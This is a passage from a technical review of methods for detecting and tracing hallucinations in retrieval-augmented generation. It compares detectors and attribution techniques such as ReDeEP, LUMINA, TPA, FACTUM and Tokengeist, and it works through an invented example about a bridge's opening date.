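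The table shows average precision (AP), which summarises precision over all thresholds. All three methods used Qwen3-8B. SAPLMA is a probe on a layer's hidden states, and RAGLens uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into more interpretable parts.

| Method | RAGTruth, raw | RAGTruth, smoothed | HalluRAG, raw | HalluRAG, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.418 | 0.508 | 0.658 | 0.713 |
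| RAGLens | 0.458 | 0.507 | 0.638 | 0.767 |
| *CORTEX* | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.725 | 0.752 |

The RAGTruth results cover only its question-answering part, where a score based on token likelihood had an AP of about 0.05. The comparison with and without documents clearly helps on this part, even after the other methods get the same smoothing. The changes $\Delta h_t$ alone had an AP of 0.473, the correction for earlier tokens added about 0.06, and smoothing added another 0.06. On HalluRAG, smoothing puts RAGLens ahead. HalluRAG is a weaker test of localisation because GPT-4o labelled whole sentences, so every token in a hallucinated sentence counts as hallucinated.

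Smoothing has a serious drawback for errors like the one in the Eiffel Tower example. A persistence of 0.993 corresponds to spans of about 143 tokens on average, far longer than most hallucinations. Consider a single suspect token between tokens with scores near zero. To label it as hallucinated, the smoothing has to switch labels twice, so the smoothed score passes 0.5 only if

$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \left(\frac{0.993}{0.007}\right)^2 \approx 20{,}000,$$

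which needs a raw score $s$ above 0.99995. Three neighbouring tokens with raw scores of 0.95 would get a smoothed score of only about 0.27 in the middle, while four would get about 0.88. A wrong year in an otherwise correct sentence could therefore disappear. *CORTEX* acknowledges that smoothing can blur the boundaries of spans and merge separate ones. A developer looking for short errors should use the raw scores or a much lower persistence.

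*CORTEX* compares using all the documents with using none, so it locates suspect answer tokens but doesn't identify the passage involved. The grid columns for those tokens can show which passage it is.

### The first token of a hallucinated span

Likelihood-based scores are much better at finding where a hallucination begins than at finding the rest of it. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, computed the next-token probabilities for RAGTruth answers from three Llama 2 models and one Mistral model. They then tested how well several measures distinguished hallucinated tokens from grounded ones at each position in a span. The clearest was entropy,

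$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. For the first token of a span, the AUROC was close to 0.8. For later tokens, it was only slightly above 0.5.

Later tokens in a hallucination look well predicted because the model predicts them from the hallucinated tokens before them. Suppose a model invents an architect's name that takes three tokens, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.97 and 0.99. The first token was uncertain, but it made the other two easy to predict. Their high probabilities show that they fit the start of the name, not that the context supports the name. The geometric mean of the three probabilities is 0.52, so averaging over the name hides most of the uncertainty at the first token.

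The median span in this data was six to eight tokens long, so most hallucinated tokens came after the first token of their span. This may partly explain why the likelihood score tested with *CORTEX* had an AUROC of only 0.47 over all tokens, although the likelihoods came from a stand-in model.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) includes heat maps in which linking words such as "the" and "which" depended mainly on earlier words in the same sentence, while words with more content also depended on distant context. Hallucinated tokens resembled the linking words in what they depended on. This is consistent with a model continuing its own sentence without drawing on the documents, but a few heat maps are weak evidence.

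An AUROC of 0.8 isn't high enough to locate an error from entropy alone. In an answer with 150 grounded tokens, about 30 would have higher entropy than the first hallucinated one. Results also varied widely between answers. Hallucinated spans often begin with a name or number, where a model may be uncertain even when it is right. Snel and Oh compared hallucinated tokens with grounded ones at various positions in the answer, but not specifically with the first tokens of grounded names and numbers. Some of the difference in entropy may therefore come from the kind of word.

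The finding also affects how to read the grid. Deleting the true source of a copied name may greatly change the probability of the name's first token but barely affect the others, in which case the first token's column is the most informative. Adding up the columns for the whole span also works, but averaging them shrinks the effect as the span gets longer. If a detector's highlighted span begins partway through a name, the developer should extend it back to the start of the name before looking for a source. An edit to the answer should also replace the whole name, since changing only the first token leaves the rest of the old name in place.

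## Judging whether the attribution identifies the cause

Attribution can show which passage triggered the flag and which made the wrong words likely. To choose a fix, a developer also needs to know why the answering model made the mistake. Better instructions won't help if the search step missed the evidence, nor will better search if the model misinterpreted the evidence it had.

In an invented example, a user asks when a bridge opened. The right year is 1930, and the answer says 1932. The same wrong sentence could have at least five causes:

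- The search step never retrieved the evidence. The context gives the bridge's length but no opening date.
- The model answered from memory. The context says 1930, but the model wrote a year it had learned in training.
- The model misread a passage or merged two facts. The context says that the bridge opened in 1930 and its toll booths in 1932.
- The model followed the wrong passage. One chunk gives 1930, and another describes a different bridge of the same name that opened in 1932.
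- The model continued an earlier error. The answer has already said that work began in 1929 and took three years. The context puts the opening in 1930, so "three" is wrong, and 1932 follows from it.

### The pattern each cause should leave

A rough model of the answering model is enough to derive the patterns for generation attribution. Suppose the probability of "1932" is a mixture,

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,m + \lambda\,r,$$

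where $m$ is the probability that memory gives to "1932", $r$ is the probability that the model's reading of the context gives to it, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the context. Real models don't combine the two this simply, but the signs of the effects should carry over.

If the context has no date, $\lambda$ is zero and $p = m$ whichever sentence we delete, so every effect is zero.

If the context says 1930 and the model reads it correctly, $r$ is zero and $p = (1-\lambda)m$. Deleting the 1930 sentence raises the probability to $m$, so the sentence's effect on the log-probability is $\log(1-\lambda)$, which is negative. This effect gets closer to zero the more the model ignores the evidence. It is −0.22 for $\lambda = 0.2$ and −0.02 for $\lambda = 0.02$.

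If the model attached the toll booths' date to the bridge, $r$ is close to 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $m = 0.05$, the probability of "1932" is 0.81. Deleting the toll-booth sentence leaves only the 1930 date and lowers the probability to 0.01, so the sentence's effect is $\log 81$, or about 4.4. The passage about the other bridge has the same effect if the model used it instead.

In a continued error, fixed-answer re-scoring keeps the words "began in 1929 and took three years". These words make "1932" likely whatever the context is, so the context units have effects near zero.

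For flag attribution, the table assumes a detector that scores a contradicted claim higher than a merely unsupported one.

| Cause | Effects on the flag score | Effects on the log-probability of "1932" |
|---|---|---|
| evidence not retrieved | all near zero | all near zero |
| answered from memory | 1930 sentence positive | 1930 sentence negative, or near zero if the model ignored it |
| misread or merged | 1930 sentence positive, toll-booth sentence zero or negative | toll-booth sentence strongly positive |
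| wrong passage followed | 1930 sentence positive, other bridge's passage zero or negative | other bridge's passage strongly positive |
| earlier error continued | 1930 sentence positive | all near zero |

The negative effects in the flag column come from text that a detector could misclassify as support. With a detector that measures only lack of support, the 1930 sentence would have an effect near zero in every row, and the flag column would be almost useless for distinguishing causes.

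### Causes that leave the same pattern

Misreading a passage and following the wrong one produce the same pattern in both columns. The other three causes each have a distinct pattern only if the detector responds to contradictions and the model gave the evidence at least some weight. The scores can therefore separate the five causes into at most four groups. If the causes were equally common and the patterns held exactly, an investigator using only the scores could name the right cause at most 80% of the time. That limit falls to 60% if the model ignored the evidence completely, because an answer from memory then looks the same as a continued error. With generation attribution alone, the limit would be 60%, or 40% if the model ignored the evidence.

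Reading the top-ranked passage helps because a person can usually see that it describes a different bridge. Treating the answer's earlier sentences as units would also help identify an error carried over from them. Duplicated evidence makes the cause harder to identify, since it can also produce effects near zero.

Flag attribution has a more basic limit, because most detectors take in only the text of the question, context and answer. Suppose two answering models write "1932" from the same context, one from memory and the other by misreading the toll-booth sentence. The detector receives identical input, so it gives identical scores in every run, and no attribution method can find a difference. The exception is a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Generation attribution with a stand-in model has the same limit, since the stand-in would also treat the two answers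 alike.

### Why removal can't find missing evidence

An effect $e_i$ exists only for a unit that is in the context. For a missing sentence $s$, the number we would want is

$$F(c) - F(c \cup \{s\}),$$

the amount by which the sentence would lower the flag score if it were there. Calculating it takes a run that contains $s$. Occlusion and sampling both use subsets of the context, and none of these contains $s$, so extra runs don't help. Shapley values have the same limitation, because they divide up the difference between the full context and the empty one.

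When the context lacks the evidence, either the search step failed to retrieve it or the collection doesn't contain it. The scores are the same in both cases because the context is the same, but the first calls for a better search step and the second for more documents.

Missing evidence can also occur alongside another cause. If the search step misses the page about the right bridge and returns one about another bridge with the same name, the model may follow the wrong page. Generation attribution then correctly gives that page a large positive effect. Filtering out the wrong page would still leave the model without a page that gives the right date, and it might answer from memory instead.

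Research on the mechanisms of hallucination mostly leaves out irrelevant or incorrect retrieved context as a cause. The detection methods *ReDeEP*, *LUMINA* and *TPA* all assume that the retrieved context is relevant and correct, so their results concern how a model goes wrong when it has good evidence.

### ReDeEP: too much stored knowledge, too little context

In the mixture formula, memory and context compete to determine each word. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for signs of this competition inside Llama2-7B-chat, using answers from RAGTruth's training set.

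They measured the use of context at the model's attention heads. For each head and answer token, they took the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights and averaged those tokens' final hidden states. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's final hidden state. They measured the use of stored knowledge at the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's hidden state separately and which earlier research had identified as a store of facts. They converted the hidden states before and after each layer into next-token probabilities and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two. A high divergence means the layer changed the prediction a lot.

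Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers changed the prediction more on hallucinated answers. The heads with the clearest differences tended to be copying heads, which carry information from one token to another, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). Sun and colleagues also report that the model more often lost information after these heads had attended to it than missed it in the first place. If that is right, many hallucinations occur even though the model attended to the relevant part of the passage.

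A weighted sum of the two scores detects hallucinations a little better than earlier methods. On RAGTruth, its AUROC was 0.746 for Llama2-7B and 0.824 for Llama2-13B, compared with 0.729 and 0.809 for the best alternatives. These results are correlations, which can arise because a score measures the cause of hallucination or a consequence of it, or because the score and hallucination both depend on something else, such as the type of task.

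Sun and colleagues therefore also intervened on the model. They added noise to the attention scores of the copying heads and, separately, amplified the output of the late feed-forward layers they had identified by correlation. Both interventions changed the likelihood of truthful answers much more than the same changes to other heads and layers did.

This is causal evidence that these components matter when the model gives a truthful answer. It is weaker evidence about hallucinations, because the experiment disturbed a model on answers it had got right. The same components may or may not cause the errors the model makes without interference.

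In a second, more relevant intervention, the program strengthened the copying heads and weakened the selected feed-forward layers whenever a token's hallucination score passed a threshold during generation. GPT-4o tended to rate the resulting answers as more truthful than those generated without the intervention. But making a model rely more on its context could help whether it had ignored the evidence or lost it partway through, so this result can't identify the cause of a particular flagged answer.

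The feed-forward score is also hard to interpret because it was lower when the model already knew the truthful answer than when it hallucinated. If the score measured how much stored knowledge the model used, we might expect the reverse. It may partly measure how much the prediction is still changing in the late layers, which would also be high when a model is guessing.

### LUMINA: checking what the signals measure

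In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) similarly argue that Sun and colleagues linked their scores to hallucination without showing that the scores measure the use of context or stored knowledge. *LUMINA* replaces both scores and tests the replacements.

Its context signal is a perturbation of the whole context, like the comparison in *CORTEX*. The model processes the same answer once with the retrieved documents and once with random irrelevant ones, and the signal is the distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities. The distance is small if the probability only moves between words with similar meanings. The signal for stored knowledge comes from the layers. Yeh and colleagues read a next-token prediction off every layer and score how late the model's final choice emerges. The hallucination score $H$ combines the two,

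$$H = \tfrac{1}{2} I - \tfrac{1}{2} E,$$

where $I$ is the stored-knowledge signal and $E$ the context signal, both averaged over the answer.

Yeh and colleagues derived four predictions that should hold if the signals are valid:

- The context signal is higher for answers written with documents than for answers written without them.
- It is higher for summaries than for question answering.
- The stored-knowledge signal is higher without documents than with them.
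- It is higher for descriptions written from structured data than for summaries.

All four held in each of four models, with $p < 0.001$. That is more checking than in *ReDeEP*, but the tests are fairly easy to pass. They used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make a very small difference statistically significant, and tokens from the same answer aren't independent. A measure of plain uncertainty might also pass some of the tests, since a model without documents is likely to be less certain.

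The fourth prediction also points to the task as a confounder. Writing business descriptions has the highest hallucination rate of RAGTruth's three tasks. If the stored-knowledge signal is also higher on that task, it will correlate with hallucination across the dataset even if it is unrelated to which descriptions contain hallucinations.

On RAGTruth, *LUMINA* had a higher AUROC than *ReDeEP* for three of the four models, by 0.007 to 0.051. The gap was much larger on HalluRAG, where *LUMINA* scored between 0.915 and 0.990 and *ReDeEP* between 0.677 and 0.787. But for Llama2-7B on HalluRAG, using the average entropy of the model's predictions as the detector gave an AUROC of 0.910, almost the same as *LUMINA*'s 0.915, so good detection on those answers doesn't require any account of how the model uses memory and context.

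Yeh and colleagues also used models to check answers that other models had written. Llama2-7B detected hallucinations in Llama3-8B's answers about as well as Llama3-8B did, or better. This helps developers who can't access the answering model's internals. It also weakens the case for treating the signals as a record of what went wrong in the answering model, because Llama2-7B didn't generate those answers. The signals must depend at least partly on how the answer's text relates to the context, which any competent model can detect.

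Yeh and colleagues tested the assumption of good retrieval by deleting up to 30% of the sentences in the retrieved documents and mixing some of them into the random documents. Detection stayed stable for three models, but AUPRC fell by more than 0.1 for Llama2-13B. The experiment measured only whether the detector still worked, so it doesn't show whether the detector's signals can distinguish missing evidence from ignored evidence.

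### TPA: seven sources instead of two

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, object that a contest between stored knowledge and context leaves out much of the model. Their method divides the probability of each answer token $y$ among seven sources:

$$P(y) = \Delta_{\text{emb}} + \Delta_{\text{norm}} + \sum_{\ell}\big(\Delta^{\ell}_{\text{ffn}} + \Delta^{\ell}_{\text{query}} + \Delta^{\ell}_{\text{context}} + \Delta^{\ell}_{\text{past}} + \Delta^{\ell}_{\text{self}}\big).$$

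The sum runs over the layers $\ell$. The first two terms are for the initial embedding (the vector the model starts from) and the final LayerNorm, which rescales the last hidden state. Each layer has one term for the feed-forward part and four for attention: the user's question, the retrieved context, the answer so far, and the token from which the model predicts the next one. Lu and colleagues compute the probability of $y$ from the hidden state before and after each component and attribute the difference to that component. These differences add up exactly to the final probability. Splitting attention into four terms is less exact because it relies on attention weights and an approximation of each head's share.

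The causes listed earlier support the objection. An account with only memory and context leaves out continued errors, in which the wrong word comes from earlier words in the answer. The "past" term represents that possibility directly.

Lu and colleagues average each source's contribution within each of 18 parts of speech, which gives 126 features per answer, and train a classifier on them. A large feed-forward contribution is normal for "the" but more suspicious for a name. The classifier's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.787 for Llama2-7B and 0.868 for Llama2-13B, both higher than *ReDeEP*'s. Removing the LayerNorm features lowered F1 by 5.83% for Llama3-8B, but removing some other sources slightly improved the result for some models.

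SHAP values, a form of Shapley value, showed which features the classifier used. A large LayerNorm contribution to numerals pushed the classifier towards "hallucination" for Llama2-7B but away from it for Llama2-13B. A developer therefore can't apply a warning sign found in one model to the other, even though the two belong to the same family and differ mainly in size.

The reversal doesn't show that LayerNorm causes hallucinations in the smaller model and prevents them in the larger one, because SHAP explains the trained classifier, and Lu and colleagues didn't intervene on LayerNorm in either language model. With 126 correlated features, a classifier can also use one feature to correct for another, so a feature's direction may change even if the mechanism is the same.

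### FACTUM: a pattern that differs between a 3B and an 8B model

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) challenges the role of stored knowledge more directly. It studies citations in long reports, each written by Llama-3.2-3B or Llama-3.1-8B from 15 documents. A citation counts as hallucinated if the cited document doesn't support the claim, even when the claim is true. A larger Llama model labelled the citations and agreed substantially with two human assessors (average Cohen's kappa of 0.68).

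At the digit of each citation, Dassen and colleagues computed four scores:

- the similarity between the citation token and the source text it attends to;
- the attention it gives to the very first token of the input, which models seem to use when combining information;
- the size of the feed-forward layers' updates to the hidden state;
- the alignment between those updates and the ones from attention.

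In both models, correct citations went with larger feed-forward updates. *ReDeEP*'s account predicts the opposite. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tasks and measures differ. *ReDeEP* measures how much a layer changes the predicted word, whereas *FACTUM* measures the length of the update vector. But it would be wrong to treat strong feed-forward activity as a general sign of hallucination.

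Correct citations had higher alignment scores than incorrect ones in the 3B model but lower scores in the 8B model, at least with the classifier that worked best for the 8B model. Dassen and colleagues conclude that the mark of a correct citation changes with scale, but two models from different releases are weak evidence for that claim. The analysis also kept all of the 3B model's heads and layers but only the top 25% of the 8B model's, chosen by their correlation with the label, so this selection may explain some of the reversal.

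The detector built on these scores had an AUROC of 0.715 for the 3B model and 0.737 for the 8B model, while *ReDeEP*'s two scores reached 0.668 and 0.536 with the same type of classifier. An AUROC of 0.536 is barely better than guessing, so *ReDeEP*'s scores carried over poorly to a new task and model. *FACTUM*'s evidence is all correlational because Dassen and colleagues didn't alter any of the four quantities to see whether the citations changed.

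### Citations that are correct but unused

A correct citation doesn't show that the model used the cited document. The model may have written the claim from memory and then picked a document that happened to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, and they distinguish whether a citation is correct from whether the model relied on the source.

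*FACTUM*'s result on feed-forward updates may reflect post-rationalisation. If a model's weights already encode a fact, its feed-forward layers may contribute strongly, and the model may also more easily identify the document that states the fact. The citation would then be correct even though the claim came from the weights. Dassen and colleagues instead interpret the strong updates as confirming the text in the context, but their data fit both interpretations.

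The answering model's own citations are therefore poor evidence of cause. Suppose the bridge answer cites the chunk about the toll booths. The model may have taken 1932 from that chunk, or it may have generated the number from its training and then cited a chunk that contains it. Generation attribution can help distinguish these cases, because deleting the chunk should sharply lower the probability of "1932" only if the model depended on it.

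### Tokengeist: the source of an error and the evidence against it

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) comes closest to testing attribution on errors whose source is known. It uses multi-turn conversations between a user and an agent, a language model that calls tools such as a booking system. A claim in the last turn may depend on an earlier reply by the agent, which itself depended on a tool result.

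Ordinary attribution examines the whole conversation in one pass and often stops at the nearest relevant turn. In one example, an agent promised that travel insurance would cover a full refund. Single-pass attribution gave the highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which said nothing about insurance. *Tokengeist* instead repeats the attribution step:

1. Attribute the claim to earlier turns and keep up to three.
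2. Stop at any turn that the user wrote.
3. From a tool result, go to the turn in which the agent called the tool.
4. Attribute each of the agent's own turns to the turns before it, and continue.

For the refund claim, this leads back to the health reason the user gave and to the user ID behind the insurance lookup. In one of the two conversation collections, the share of original sources found rose from 18% to 87% on average with two attention-based scorers.

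Of the benchmark's 3,970 claims, 108 have a hallucination tag. For these claims, Tang and colleagues distinguish the turn that the error came from and the turn that would have corrected it. One user asked an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to leave the flight alone. The agent cancelled the flight anyway. The first request is the source of the error, and the later message is the evidence the agent should have followed.

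The table gives F1 for finding each kind of turn, starting from the wrong claim. Average attention takes the mean over all heads, AT2 uses learned weights for the heads, and AttnTrace averages attention over random subsets of the context.

| Scorer | Procedure | Source of the error | Evidence for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | repeated | 0.657 | 0.281 |
| AT2 | repeated | 0.664 | 0.263 |
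| AttnTrace | repeated | 0.636 | 0.280 |
| Average attention | single pass | 0.155 | 0.296 |
| AT2 | single pass | 0.178 | 0.286 |
| AttnTrace | single pass | 0.249 | 0.207 |

With every scorer, repeated attribution is much better at finding the source of the error than the evidence for the correct answer. This agrees with the patterns derived for the bridge example, where generation attribution credits the toll-booth sentence and not the 1930 date. But this result depends on repetition. In a single pass, average attention and AT2 did poorly at both tasks, and found the correct evidence more often than the source of the error.

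Tang and colleagues then replaced 19 wrong values with the right ones and ran the attribution again on the same conversations. In one case, they changed the end of an appointment from "02:00 PM" to "02:00 AM", the time in the tool result. For the corrected values, average attention found the direct evidence with an F1 of 0.903, even in a single pass. The result depended on which words the attribution had to explain, so a developer should not expect to find the passage with the right answer by running attribution on the wrong one.

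Tang and colleagues divide the errors into three types. In a wrong-value transformation, the agent distorts a value from an earlier turn, which corresponds to misreading. In a stale-context error, it follows an outdated instruction or state, which is similar to following the wrong passage. In the third type, the agent invents something that no earlier turn supports, and they say there is no source to recover. This type would include answers from memory and answers to questions whose evidence is missing.

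Several differences limit what the experiment implies for RAG. A basic RAG system answers in one turn, so the procedure has no earlier replies to work through. It could still apply to a system that summarises its chunks before answering, or to a continued error, where it would trace "1932" to "three years" and then "three" to the context. The figures for hallucinated claims come from attention-based scorers rather than from removing text. Tang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on the benchmark as a whole, where repetition helped too, but they don't report its results for hallucinated claims separately.

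The "known" sources are also judgements about the text. Language models drew up the reference graphs, and the final version came mostly from a majority vote among the models. Three of the authors had reviewed 100 graphs from an earlier version and accepted 95%. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with these graphs doesn't establish what happened inside the model that wrote the claim. For one of the two collections, GPT-4.1 wrote the claims, while much smaller open models did the attribution.

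### No test of flag attribution against a known cause

*ReDeEP*, *LUMINA*, *TPA*, *FACTUM* and *Tokengeist* include no experiment that attributes a detector's flag and compares the result with a known cause of the error, so none of them can support a claim that flag attribution identifies causes. These five papers are a small part of the field, and such a test may exist elsewhere.

*Tokengeist* has errors with labelled sources but no detector, since it starts from claims that annotators had already marked. The interventions in *ReDeEP* change known components, but they measure the effect on the likelihood of truthful answers, not on a detector's flag. Minimal pairs, in which the experimenter adds a contradicting sentence to the context, test whether an attribution finds what changed the detector's output. The added sentence causes the flag but not the answer's wording, because the answer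 was written beforehand.

A proper test would produce the errors on purpose. An experimenter could take questions that a model answers correctly and create one condition at a time by withholding the evidence, adding a passage about a namesake, or starting the answer with a false statement. An error that appears only under one condition has a known cause. The experimenter would then attribute the flags without knowing the conditions and see how often the attribution pattern identified the right one. Misreadings and answers from memory would be harder to produce deliberately, because both happen inside the model with the right evidence present.

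## Confirming a suspected cause and acting on it

A developer can test a suspected cause of a single flagged answer by removing it and checking whether the error disappears. For example, suppose an answer dates a bridge to 1932, but the context gives 1930 for the bridge and 1932 for its toll booths. Generation attribution links the answer to the toll-booth sentence, so the developer suspects that the model attached that date to the bridge.

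### Editing the passage and re-scoring the answer

The test that takes the least compute is to edit the suspected sentence and re-score the same answer with the answering model. Occlusion has already measured the effect of deleting the sentence, so a smaller edit, such as changing the toll booths' date to 1934, is more informative. If the probability of "1932" falls about as far as it did after the deletion, the model was responding to the date. If it hardly changes, the model may have responded to something else in the sentence or to the gap left by the deletion.

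Testing the detector requires a different edit. Changing the toll-booth sentence shouldn't clear a correct flag, because the context still gives 1930 and the answer 1932. Changing "1930" to "1932" in the other sentence should clear it. That edit confirms what the flag depends on but doesn't improve the answer.

### Counting how often the error returns

Re-scoring can show that the old wording has become less likely, but not what the model would write instead. To find out, the developer generates several new answers from each version of the context, keeping the model, prompt and sampling settings the same. The table gives invented counts for ten answers per version.

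| Context | "1932" | "1934" | "1930" | Another year or no date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| toll-booth sentence deleted | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| equally long sentence about paint deleted | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| toll booths' date changed to 1934 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| no context | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The developer needs the new answers from the original context as a baseline. The original answer is under investigation because it contained an error, and with random sampling that error may have been rare. If the original context had produced "1932" in only 3 of 10 new answers, a count of 2 after the edit would be very weak evidence that the edit reduced the error.

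The deletion reduces the number of answers with the error from 9 in 10 to 2 in 10. If the edit had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.5% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Deleting the sentence about paint still gives 8 errors, so the shorter text can't explain most of the fall. Ten answers are enough to detect an effect this large, but not a moderate one. A fall from 9 to 6 would have a p-value of about 0.30, and 2 errors in 10 are compatible with a true error rate from 3% to 56%.

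Changing the date gives the clearest evidence of a misreading, because seven answers now say the bridge opened in 1934. The model is making the same mistake with a different year, so counting only the answers that say "1932", which fell from 9 to 1, would wrongly suggest that the edit had solved the problem.

If the system always picks the most likely token, all ten answers will be nearly identical. The developer can then turn on random sampling or ask the question in ten slightly different ways, though either change makes the test less like the deployed system. It also helps to define the error in advance and to label the answers without knowing which context produced them. After trying many edits, the developer should retest the most successful one on newly generated answers, because an ineffective edit can look good by chance.

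### Adding evidence or removing all of it

If the context never says when the bridge opened, the developer can add the missing evidence. Suppose that adding it cuts the error from 9 in 10 to 1 in 10, while an irrelevant passage in the same place leaves it at 9 in 10. The model can then use the evidence when it is present, which suggests that the fault is in retrieval. The real passage from the collection makes a better test than a sentence written for the purpose, because it may be harder for the model to use. If the error persists after the evidence is added, its absence can't be the whole cause.

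Asking the question with no context shows what the model generates from memory. The developer has to remove any instruction to answer only from the documents, or the model may decline to answer. In the table, the model gives 1932 in 2 of 10 answers without context, which could account for the two errors that remain after the deletion. A count of 9 would make memory a serious alternative explanation, but wouldn't prove that this answer came from memory.

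When an error carries over from earlier in the answer, the developer has to edit the answer itself. For example, if the answer says that work began in 1929 and took three years, the developer can change "three years" to "one year", keep everything before it, and have the model regenerate everything after it.

### When the error doesn't go away

A null result doesn't rule out the suspected passage. If a second chunk repeats the toll booths' date, deleting either copy alone might leave the error rate at 9 in 10, while deleting both would cut it to 2 in 10. The developer should look for other statements of the same date, including indirect ones such as "two years after the bridge", and edit them all together before ruling the passage out.

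The model's memory can also contain the same error as a passage, so that either one is enough to produce it. Deleting the passage can't reveal its role in that case, but changing the date from 1932 to 1934 in every copy might. An answer from memory would still give 1932, so any answer that gives 1934 must have come from the passage.

### Editing a step and rerunning an agent

Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, use a similar test on agents that answer scientific questions with tools such as literature search. Their framework, SCHEMA, starts from the record of a run that ended in a wrong answer:

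1. A language model extracts the factual claims in each step and checks them against published papers and the web.
2. Another model picks one or more claims that several sources refute and rewrites that part of the record, changing as little as possible.
3. The program restores the agent's state from just before the edit, and the agent continues from there.
4. If the new final answer is right, the framework certifies the edited claims as the root cause. Otherwise it tries other claims until it reaches a limit on attempts.

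The procedure corrected 65 of 141 wrong answers to questions about proteins (46.1%). It corrected 33 of the 68 errors in which the agent had the right evidence but linked it to the wrong answer (49%), and 13 of the 36 that were based on a false fact (36%). Feng and colleagues attribute the lower rate for false facts to later steps building on the false premise and amplifying it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

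The ground truth is the benchmark's answer key, which shows whether the final answer is right but not what caused the error. Restoring the earlier state keeps everything before the edit the same, but the agent still regenerates everything after it. Feng and colleagues report no reruns without the edit, so we can't tell how often a second try would have succeeded on its own. If an unedited rerun had a 15% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 48% of the time.

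The edit also does more than correct a claim, because the rewriting prompt has the agent state that its earlier inference lacked support and examine the choices again from scratch. That alone could improve an answer, even if the corrected claim was unrelated to the error. A fairer control would insert the same invitation to reconsider without the correction.

### Tracing a claim back through several generation steps

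*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) locates errors in systems that generate text in stages, for example by summarising each chapter of a book and then combining the summaries. It traces one claim from the final text back through the stages without rerunning them. In each round, a language model selects relevant sentences from the texts one stage earlier and judges whether they fully support the claim. If a chapter summary supports the claim but the chapter itself doesn't, the error probably entered when the model wrote that summary.

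People labelled whether the source supported each of the final claims, 734 from summaries of 22 books and 560 from answers about a collection of 1,479 news articles. These labels don't record where an error entered, so the accuracy figures based on them measure how well a method detects errors and can't show whether it locates their origin.

*VeriTrail* stops after a chosen number of consecutive "not fully supported" verdicts. With a limit of three, its precision on unsupported claims was 75.6% for the books and 84.5% for the news, and its recall was 70.8% and 55.9%. With a limit of one, recall rose to 86.5% and 89.8%, but precision fell to 44.1% and 55.1%. With GPT-4o, the three-verdict version cost $1.20 per claim for the books and $2.12 for the news, not far below the estimates of $1.65 and $2.41 for human annotation. Cheaper models cut the cost of the one-verdict version to 14 cents or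 less.

Like the repeated attribution in *Tokengeist*, the method needs intermediate text, so it suits RAG systems that summarise their chunks before answering. Even then, it finds earlier text that agrees with the claim, which may not be the text the model used.

### Showing a reviewer where to look

Attribution can save a reviewer time even when it doesn't identify a cause. For the bridge answer, a tool could highlight "1932" and display it next to the sentences about the opening and the toll booths. A reviewer would probably spot the mistake in seconds.

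Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a version of this with a language model as the reviewer. They used ContextCite to find the sentences that contributed most to an answer by Llama-3-8B, then gave the same model only those sentences and asked whether the answer was correct. They used its probability of "yes" as the verification score. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, this score separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the score the model produced when given the whole context. The labels recorded whether answers were correct, not whether the context supported them, and the experiment doesn't show whether human reviewers would benefit as much.

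### Pruning the context

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also had the model answer again using only the highest-ranked sentences, keeping 2 to 16 for HotpotQA and 8 to 128 for Natural Questions. On average, the new answers matched the reference answers better on both datasets. The original contexts held a lot of irrelevant text, which language models often handle badly.

Keeping only the top-ranked sentences may be unsafe for a flagged answer, even if it improves answers on average. In the bridge example, the toll-booth sentence ranks highest and the 1930 sentence last, so this method would discard the right date and leave the wrong one. Keeping sentences with large effects in either direction is safer.

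The opposite approach of dropping the toll-booth sentence works in the invented counts, but only for this question. The sentence is true, and another user may ask about the toll booths, so a developer should leave it in the collection and look for a fix that helps with similar questions, such as an instruction to check what each date refers to.

### Telling the model which words are suspect

A system can also ask the answering model to revise a flagged answer. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether pointing out the suspect words helps. They applied their detector, RAGLens, to 450 RAGTruth answers by Llama2-7B. The model revised each answer under two conditions. In one, it received only the detector's verdict on the whole answer. In the other, it also received the suspect tokens and an explanation. The table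 gives the share of answers that each judge considered hallucinated.

| Judge | Original | After answer-level feedback | After token-level feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| People (45 answers) | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

Every judge preferred token-level feedback, but the advantage was only 7 to 14 of the 450 answers for the model judges and about 3 of the 45 for people. The token-level version also contained more information, so the gain may come partly from the explanation. Highlighting random words would have been a useful control. The result shows that locating an error can help with revision, but not that perturbation locates it well enough, because RAGLens finds its tokens from the model's internal features.

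### Deleting or rewriting unsupported claims

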